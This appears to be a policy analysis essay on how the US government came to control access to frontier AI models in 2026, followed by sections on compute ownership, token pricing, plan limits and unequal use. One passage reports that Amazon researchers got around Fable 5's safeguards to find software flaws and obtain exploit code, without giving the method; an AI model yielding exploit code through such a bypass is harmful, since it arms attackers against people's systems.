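The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with these steps:

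1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides how skilled at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
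4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, although press reports often described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also doesn't define "trusted partner", and that a developer and the government could in principle restrict a model to those partners indefinitely.

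An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order couldn't have done so lawfully, because it invokes no statute that would support a licensing scheme. But Levi and colleagues, who advise companies at the law firm Skadden, warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or want to become trusted partners themselves.

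### The June directive against Anthropic

Ten days later, the government issued an order that Anthropic could not decline. The company had put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

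Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained the legal mechanism in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. The Biden administration had mostly exempted emerging technologies from that doctrine because it worried about the effect on American business.

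In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Judging by the public evidence, the directive did not prevent anyone from getting an unusual ability.

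The government eased the controls in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

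### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned an open release of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. The day before, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked the company not to go ahead with it. OpenAI instead began with a preview for a small group of partners.

It is unclear how much say the government had over that group. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's public announcement said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which does not imply that officials chose them.

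Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The German broadcaster DW described the launch as imminent that week. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had intended.

No law required OpenAI to agree. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards what happened to Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic directive. Both could be true, since a company might cooperate willingly at first and then find that it had no safe way to stop.

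### From the July reports to the December deadlines

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The report, reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, which doesn't settle whether officials were choosing who could use the models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House calls participation voluntary.

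Quartz (2026) reported that Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse, would approve partners. The June order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gave it no role in deciding who gets a model.

Later events suggest the government's role was narrower than the July reports implied, at least for Anthropic, which still decides most applications to its cyber programme itself.

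The order's voluntary framework was ready in early August. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, so the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

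On 29 September, Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also doesn't cover who may use the companies' models.

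CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time as the January deadline. It has 120 days to do so, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

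The least visible intervention concerned research rather than a product. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did so.

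According to interstice (2026), who reposted the article on the forum LessWrong, its most interesting disclosure is that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, there have been more delays than are publicly known.

### Which powers the government has used

| Power | What the government did | Basis | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a model early | Tested Fable 5's safeguards and previewed GPT-5.6 before launch | Companies' consent | Up to 30 days per model under the June order |
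| Delay it | Had Fable 5 withdrawn and GPT-5.6 held back | Export controls for Fable 5, a request for GPT-5.6 | 19 days, and at least 12 |
| Choose its users | Approved US organisations for Mythos 5, and reportedly individual customers for GPT-5.6 | As above | Days or weeks in the known cases |
| Use it with fewer restrictions | Pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on military use | Contracts, and the power to blacklist a supplier | Unresolved since February |

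Only the export controls could force a developer to withhold a model. According to Just Security, courts would probably be quick to block a mandatory permit system that no statute authorizes, so the voluntary framework depends on companies' goodwill and their fear of another letter from the Commerce Department.

Export controls are also poorly suited to deciding what Americans may use. The controls affected American customers in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. As developers check more customers' identities, they could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. That would probably make the controls easier for the government to use, because fewer American customers would complain.

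### The case for these powers

Before June, companies alone decided who got a dangerous model first. They know their models well, but they don't know everything that intelligence agencies know about attackers, and nobody elected them. DW reports that US officials worry Russia or China could use advanced models to find flaws in software. A government that gets early access to such a model can fix flaws in its own systems first.

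Governments can also help organisations that a developer might overlook. The June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

Some of the companies want the government to have such a role, if its rules are clear. Anthropic objected to the June directive, but in the same statement it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. According to Just Security, an OpenAI executive told Politico that no single developer should make such decisions alone. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticized how the administration acted, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

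### The objections

OpenAI complied with its arrangement but said that government access of this kind shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. Anthropic objected to the standard for withdrawing a model. It argued that if one narrow way round the safeguards is enough, hardly any model could stay on sale, because nobody knows how to prevent every such bypass.

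Technology policy specialists mostly criticized the lack of preparation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, said the government had hired none of the experts it needed and now ran an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reports. Others questioned the motive, and one reaction in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was that the directive continued the administration's feud with Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this, since it suggests officials would have worried about any model that capable. But it doesn't show that they treated the two companies equally, because OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order.

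Civil-liberties groups fear political abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines that the government could hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested releases its own. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under an unpublished framework.

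The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the three agencies responsible for the tests can carry them out. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The institute also asks who has the final say if the 30 days run out before the testers finish or while they disagree with the developer.

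Leading developers might come to like the system, according to Just Security, because they could help write the rules, become trusted partners and exclude smaller competitors.

Andrew Curran, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that delaying releases doesn't slow training, so the public falls further behind the companies' own staff while Chinese developers catch up. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, also thinks the limits could help Chinese rivals win. Delays of 12 or 19 days are short compared with the roughly three months the public waited for a Mythos-class model after Anthropic's staff and partners got one. But the policy could easily double that wait if a month of government access and an open-ended period for trusted partners became routine.

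### Where Congress stands

None of the main bills on frontier AI had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would give the power to delay a firm legal basis.
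- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The Center for American Progress wants any such law to require disclosure of each restriction, allow companies to challenge it in court, and perhaps let Congress overrule it. Until Congress passes a law, the next president could drop the June framework as easily as Trump created it.

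### Do governments have the best systems?

A government can control who else gets access to AI without having the best AI itself. The public record suggests that American agencies mostly use models from the same companies as everyone else. The technology site Doolpa (2026) reported in May that seven companies' models were to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that more than 1.3 million defence staff used the Pentagon's general platform, GenAI.mil. A secret government model could exist, but no public evidence points to one that is ahead of the developers' internal models.

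Under the June order, agencies get brief early access to a model, after the developer's own staff have had it. If the length of task that frontier models can do doubles every 3.6 months, a 30-day lead means tasks about a fifth longer. Agencies may also not be allowed to use the model for their own work in that time, because the order permits restrictions on use as well as disclosure.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what happens when a developer refuses the government's terms. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the dispute began early in 2026, when talks about using Anthropic's models in classified settings broke down. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally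 reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic.

Weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and parts of the government wanted it even though the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's technology. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies adopt Anthropic's new models despite the designation.

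The courts have split. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

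The government could punish a developer for refusing its terms, but by early December it had not made Anthropic accept them. It has more leverage over companies that value defence contracts highly or that have a close rival willing to take their place. Mondaq reports that the government has also proposed contract terms that would let it use any AI it buys for all lawful purposes. If every major supplier accepted them, agencies would have the fourth power without another dispute.

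This record supports a weaker claim than the one in *Situational Awareness*. The US government has become an early user and an occasional gatekeeper of frontier models, but it doesn't run their development. It might next become a part-owner of AI companies, as RUSI's Hurel notes that Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in them after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

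### Foreign models and Chinese control

The June directive didn't cover Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5. American rules can restrict what Americans do with a Chinese model, but they can't withdraw published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The best-known chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which affects how good future Chinese models are but not who can run the ones already released.

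The US government can therefore control access to a new capability for roughly the number of months that open-weight models lag behind American ones. After that, the companies that publish the weights, and the government they answer to, decide who gets access.

The Chinese government has ample means to intervene. Under the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules mainly govern what people in China can read, and they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public there. China also keeps a list of technologies whose export it restricts. It added some AI technologies to the list in 2020, during the dispute over the sale of TikTok, and could presumably add the weights of frontier models.

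The Chinese government evidently did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, although the model could write working browser exploits. One likely reason is that publishing models gives China influence abroad. According to RUSI, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. But as Chinese models get better at attacking software, they could increasingly threaten China's own networks, which gives its government more reason to prevent their publication. A Chinese ban on publishing the weights of strong models would do more to preserve the American government's control over access than anything Washington could do alone.

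### Where this leaves US allies

The directive of 12 June made no exception for allies. British and German customers lost Fable 5 when everyone else did, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards before launch. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some organisations, all of them American. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its foreign partners.

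European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the directive. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it. But it can't use these powers to make an American company supply a model that Washington has barred from export.

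Allies have responded by trying to depend less on American models. The European Commission has proposed a package of measures to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. It is doubtful that these projects can come near the frontier, and RUSI questions how independent they would be.

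### Two older technologies that governments released

Governments have restricted civilian technology for security reasons before and later relented. From 1990 the US military deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, and civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. By then many users were cancelling much of the error with corrections from ground stations, some run by the US Coast Guard. The military had also shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade it worldwide.

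Encryption followed a similar course. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a less restrictive list in 1996, and regulators loosened the rules again while an appeal was pending (SAN, *The US has classified code as weapons before*, 2026).

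In both cases, the restriction became easy to get around and costly to maintain. If AI follows the same pattern, governments will stop restricting a given ability once comparable open-weight models are widely available. Over ten years, governments would then impose a series of short restrictions, each on a new ability.

There are reasons to expect AI to stay under tighter control than encryption or GPS. An encryption program kept working for anyone who had copied it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can cut a user off at any time. GPS accuracy had a natural end point, but with AI a government can free last year's model and restrict this year's, so it never has to give up control over access. An export ban on encryption mostly kept people from getting a tool for protection, while a frontier cyber model can also be used to attack people, which gives officials a better argument for delaying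 its release.

Bernstein's victory may not help AI developers much either. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. Even if they are, a right to publish weights would do little for customers of a company that does not want to publish them.

The precedents therefore fit open-weight models better than hosted ones. By 2036 the US government will probably have stopped trying to control abilities found in models anyone can download, but it could still decide who gets access to the newest hosted models for their first weeks or months.

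## Do price, scarce computing power and skill divide users?

Most people who use AI never go through vetting or notice export controls, and they can use the best models on general sale if they pay. They are still divided by how much computing they can afford, whether the developer has enough chips to serve them, and what they manage to do with the model's output.

### Owners, renters and users of AI chips

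Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on peak speed, so it is only a rough guide to what the chips achieve in practice. It also misses some owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to their owners, so the 71% shows which companies collect rent and can refuse customers, not which have the best AI. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous fleets of chips, but their own AI labs appear to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

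Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates AI chip use rather than ownership. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
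| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough guess of 16 million running worldwide at that point, which would put the five developers' share at a bit less than 40%. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. The rest of the world's chips are used to select advertisements and videos, run open-weight models, serve smaller developers, and work on areas such as biology and robotics.

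OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its customers, who number around a billion. If that split still held in December, the company had roughly one H100 for every 1,150 users and the same total amount of computing power for research. Staff may use the same model as customers, but they have far more computing power per person.

Governments and universities own a shrinking share of AI supercomputing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the public sector's share of capacity across about 500 large systems fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance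 of xAI's Colossus.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower still. State-backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States accounted for around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of those chips too, according to Epoch AI.

A public body that owns no chips can still rent them, as OpenAI does, but it may not be able to meet the terms. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says that cloud companies used to rent out clusters of chips without a long commitment but now want contracts of several years, often with 30% upfront and sometimes with a guarantor. A university department with a two-year grant could hardly sign such a contract. Chip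 owners can also refuse to rent. Meta considered letting Anthropic have some of its chips this year but decided against it for now.

### Why AI gets cheaper and bills get bigger

The price of a given level of ability keeps falling. OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, its small, economical model, according to an earlier version of its *Flagship models* price list. OpenAI lists the successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50. The price of the mid-range Sol model halved between the same two generations, from $4 and $20 to $2 and $10. If each successor is at least as good as the model it replaced, the same work cost about half as much within months.

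List prices are imperfect evidence, because a developer can cut them to win customers even if its costs haven't fallen. The Wall Street Journal report cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that the hourly cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% over the past year, when the rent for an ageing chip would normally fall. Cheaper chips therefore can't explain the fall in token prices, which must have come from other causes, such as more efficient models, newer chips or thinner profit margins.

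Prices have fallen less at the top of the range. The current version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for its model. Both companies charged $10 and $50 for the previous versions of these models. Astra costs 80 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna.

A user's bill can rise even while every listed price falls, because the number of tokens matters more than the price of each. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each of which uses its own tokens. If the tokens a job needs grow in proportion to its length, and the longest job a frontier model can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then the largest feasible job would use ten times as many tokens after a year. The price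 per token would have to fall by 90% to keep the cost of that job level, and the latest cut was 20%. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, since models may well learn to use fewer tokens.

People can also pay for speed. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for an answer get 40% off. In fields like trading or network defence, where the first to react wins, people who pay for faster answers have an advantage over those using the same model at a slower speed.

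Vetted users may also pay more. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security teams, at $20 and $100, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra.

A person with an ordinary task and a fixed budget gets more AI every year, as the theory of fixed budgets predicts. But someone who needs the hardest job done quickly may pay more, as Leicht expects.

### What each budget buys

The consumer plans differ in which models they offer as well as in how much use they allow. The table draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and on Anthropic's plan comparison and *Claude Fable models on your plan*. It lists monthly prices where those pages or the companies' other help pages state them.

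| Plan | Strongest model at no extra charge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-5.6 Luna | No set limit on everyday text messages, separate limits on files and images |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | Astra, for agent work | Roughly 5 to 45 GPT-6 Astra messages every five hours, and a weekly limit |
| ChatGPT Pro, $100 to $500 | Astra, in chat as well | A larger allowance, with no five-hour limit on agent work |
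| Claude Free | Sonnet | A small allowance |
| Claude Pro | Opus | Fable only at pay-as-you-go rates |
| Claude Max, $100 | Fable | Five times Pro's allowance, up to half of it on Fable |
| Claude Ultra | Fable | Ten times Pro's weekly allowance, up to half of it on Fable |
| Claude Enterprise, usage-based | Fable | The employer pays list price for every token |

Free users get plenty of access to a modest model. A Plus subscriber can use the same allowance for 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, or an estimated 350 to 3,000 messages to GPT-6 Luna.

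Colleagues can have different access to AI depending on which seats their employer buys. Anthropic charges $25 a month for a standard seat on its Team plan and $125 for a premium one, and only the premium seat includes Fable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists a limit of 15 messages a month to the Pro models on a standard seat and 50 a week on a premium one. Two colleagues with different seats could reasonably disagree about how good AI is.

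Plans are hard to compare because neither company says how many tokens an allowance contains. List prices are easier to compare. A job in which an agent reads a million tokens and writes 300,000 costs $20 on GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 for reading and $12 for writing), $5 on GPT-6.2 Sol, and 25 cents on GPT-6 Luna.

| Budget | Jobs on Astra | Jobs on Sol | Jobs on Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 | 4 | 80 |
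| $200 | 10 | 40 | 800 |
| $2,400 | 120 | 480 | 9,600 |

The last row shows what OpenAI's median researcher used in a day in October. That would be enough for 120 jobs on the best model, while someone spending $20 a month at list prices could afford one such job a month.

The table exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a subscription may well include more tokens than its price would buy, and text that the model has recently read costs a twentieth of the normal price to read again. But it also understates the difference by counting a job on Luna as equal to a job on Astra, when eighty failed attempts on Luna would be worth less than one success on Astra.

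### Rationing, and whether new data centres will end it

Developers share out scarce chips by other means as well as price. In the spring of 2026, heavy demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, caused frequent outages. The company looked for computing power wherever it could, and in May it announced that it would rent some from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, in a deal that could be worth up to $45 billion.

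Anthropic then rationed Fable 5 by plan. In July it removed the model from the allowance on its cheaper paid plans and charged for each use instead. Noqta (2026), a technology site, reported that Anthropic promised to make Fable 5 a standard subscription feature again once it had the capacity. By December, Max, Ultra and the premium seats included Fable, but Pro subscribers still paid for each use. Anthropic also gives users on every plan above Pro priority at busy times.

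OpenAI's record is more mixed. That July it temporarily dropped the five-hour limit for paying users, as Android Authority reported. In August it stopped limiting how many text messages free users could send, which it called a step toward "more abundant intelligence" (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers*). Later it doubled the agent allowance on its $100 and $500 plans but left Plus unchanged.

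In December, OpenAI merged the allowance for ordinary chat with the one for agents and changed how it counts usage, so subscribers could hit their limits up to 40% sooner. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance on seven minutes of file analysis. OpenAI says it was correcting a billing mistake, so the change isn't clear evidence of a shortage of computing power. Still, $20 a month buys less heavy work than it did in November.

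Taken together, these changes suggest that ordinary chat is hardly rationed any more, while heavy use of the best models still is.

The chip shortage is harder on smaller companies. One start-up in the Y Combinator programme needed 120 chips for two months and couldn't find a contract that short, so Y Combinator set up a shared cluster for its companies. Arcee, which develops open-weight models, had a deal for money and chips that fell through when its partner's data centre was late. Such shortages could later affect the public, because Arcee is one of the few Western companies trying to supply models that anyone can download.

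Even employees of Google, the largest owner of computing power, do not always get as much of it as they want. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, then cut his team's computing in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. When a company has to ration computing power among its own leading researchers, customers who want more capacity must compete with them for it.

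The optimistic view is that the shortage of computing power will ease as more data centres are built. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of that year and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic has signed expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google. Hoarding may also explain part of today's shortage. Some companies have signed contracts for more capacity than they need because they fear they couldn't get it later, and a few start-ups are already reselling what they can't use. If buyers became confident about supply, some of this spare capacity would return to the market.

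The strongest evidence against the optimistic case is the rising price of renting a chip. Rents rose by 60% over the year to October 2026 even though supply tripled in 2025, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Announcements of data centres are also an unreliable guide to what gets built. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Journal that many projects have shrunk or disappeared after being announced.

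New capacity may not go to ordinary customers. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total triples. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if those rates continued and Anthropic also quadrupled its computing power each year. Starting from a combined share of 20%, the two companies would have about 80% of the world's AI computing within five years. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

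The supply of computing power would keep growing even if spending slowed, because even a constant budget adds chips each year and the chips keep improving. New data centres will therefore probably end the rationing of any particular ability within a year or two after it appears. They are much less likely to end the rationing of the newest models, because longer agent runs and the developers' own research can use almost any amount of computing power.

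### How much people use the AI they have

People who are allowed to use AI, or even pay for it, may not use it much. Developers' user counts don't show how much each person uses it, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as someone who runs agents all night.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is a better measure. Generative AI assisted about 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024, according to the baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, the institute asks the panel's several hundred computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists for forecasts. The median expert expected the share to be 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, while members of the public expected 10% in 2030.

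The experts gave these answers before November 2025, so they hadn't seen any of the models released in 2026. A prediction market on the same question, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, has a midpoint between 20% and 25%. That is slightly higher than the experts' forecast, but traders staked very little play money, so the market is weak evidence.

The LEAP forecast is for use to grow four-and-a-half-fold in five years, which is slow compared with the technology. The length of task that models can do has recently been growing tenfold a year. The forecast could be too low, especially if agents start working without a person at the keyboard. It's unclear how a survey of work hours would count an agent that works while its user is asleep.

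The forecast is also an average, so it doesn't show how unequal use will be. If 18% of work hours involve AI, every worker might use it for about seven hours of a 40-hour week, or 18% of workers might use it all day while the rest never do.

Use appears to be uneven even among people with the same access. OpenAI's researchers all have free access to the company's best models, yet the researcher at the 90th percentile uses them nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. Price can't explain that gap, though some of it must reflect differences in their jobs.

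So far, AI has brought modest gains at work. ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the UN's labour agency, draws on experiments, company data and representative surveys from seven countries, including Germany, Korea and the United States. It finds that productivity gains are real but uneven, and that many are unverified. Workers say that AI saves them a few per cent of their working hours. This fits the view in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations absorb AI slowly. However, because the review dates from May 2026, most of its evidence must come from weaker models than those now on sale.

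Knowing which jobs a cheap model can handle is also a skill, and it saves money. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that businesses with mounting AI bills realised they didn't need the most advanced models for most tasks, and increasingly gave some of the work to cheap open-weight models from China. In the example above, a firm that moves half of its Astra jobs to Luna without losing quality cuts its bill almost in half.

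### Who gains from the same tool

If skill divides users, people who get the same tool at the same time should end up further apart. Experiments that test this directly have produced conflicting results.

Some earlier workplace studies found that AI narrowed the gap in performance between workers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. The least experienced agents improved most, and the best ones gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could pass on the habits of good agents to new agents.

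A trial in Sierra Leone found the opposite. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. But the students who were already stronger gained most, so the tutor also widened the gap between students.

Other tutoring trials suggest that a tool can fail to help. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* (2026) that practice software produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The students seldom used the tutor. At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course.

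The call centre and classroom results may differ because the tool does different things for its users. A support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, so the tool supplies the skill that a novice lacks. A student still has to do the learning, and one who already understands fractions can ask better questions about them. A simpler reason may be that experienced support agents have little room to improve at routine calls. On any measure with a ceiling, weaker performers have more to gain. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and a handful of studies with different tools, ages and tasks can't settle the question.

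The trials therefore only weakly support the claim that skill will divide users in general. Skill will probably divide them where they have to frame the problem and judge the answer, and much less where they can use the output directly. Most of the trials also compare individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about organisations.

Better agents could eventually make skill less important. OpenAI advises customers that more reasoning effort can't make up for missing files, permissions or information, so for now people who know what to give the model have an advantage that a larger budget can't replace. If agents learn to work out what they need, an unskilled user with a large budget could have a thousand subagents try different approaches to a problem, which a skilled user with $20 could not afford. Skill would then matter most in the next few years, while agents still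 need careful handling, and money would matter more after that.

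## What would confirm or refute each forecast

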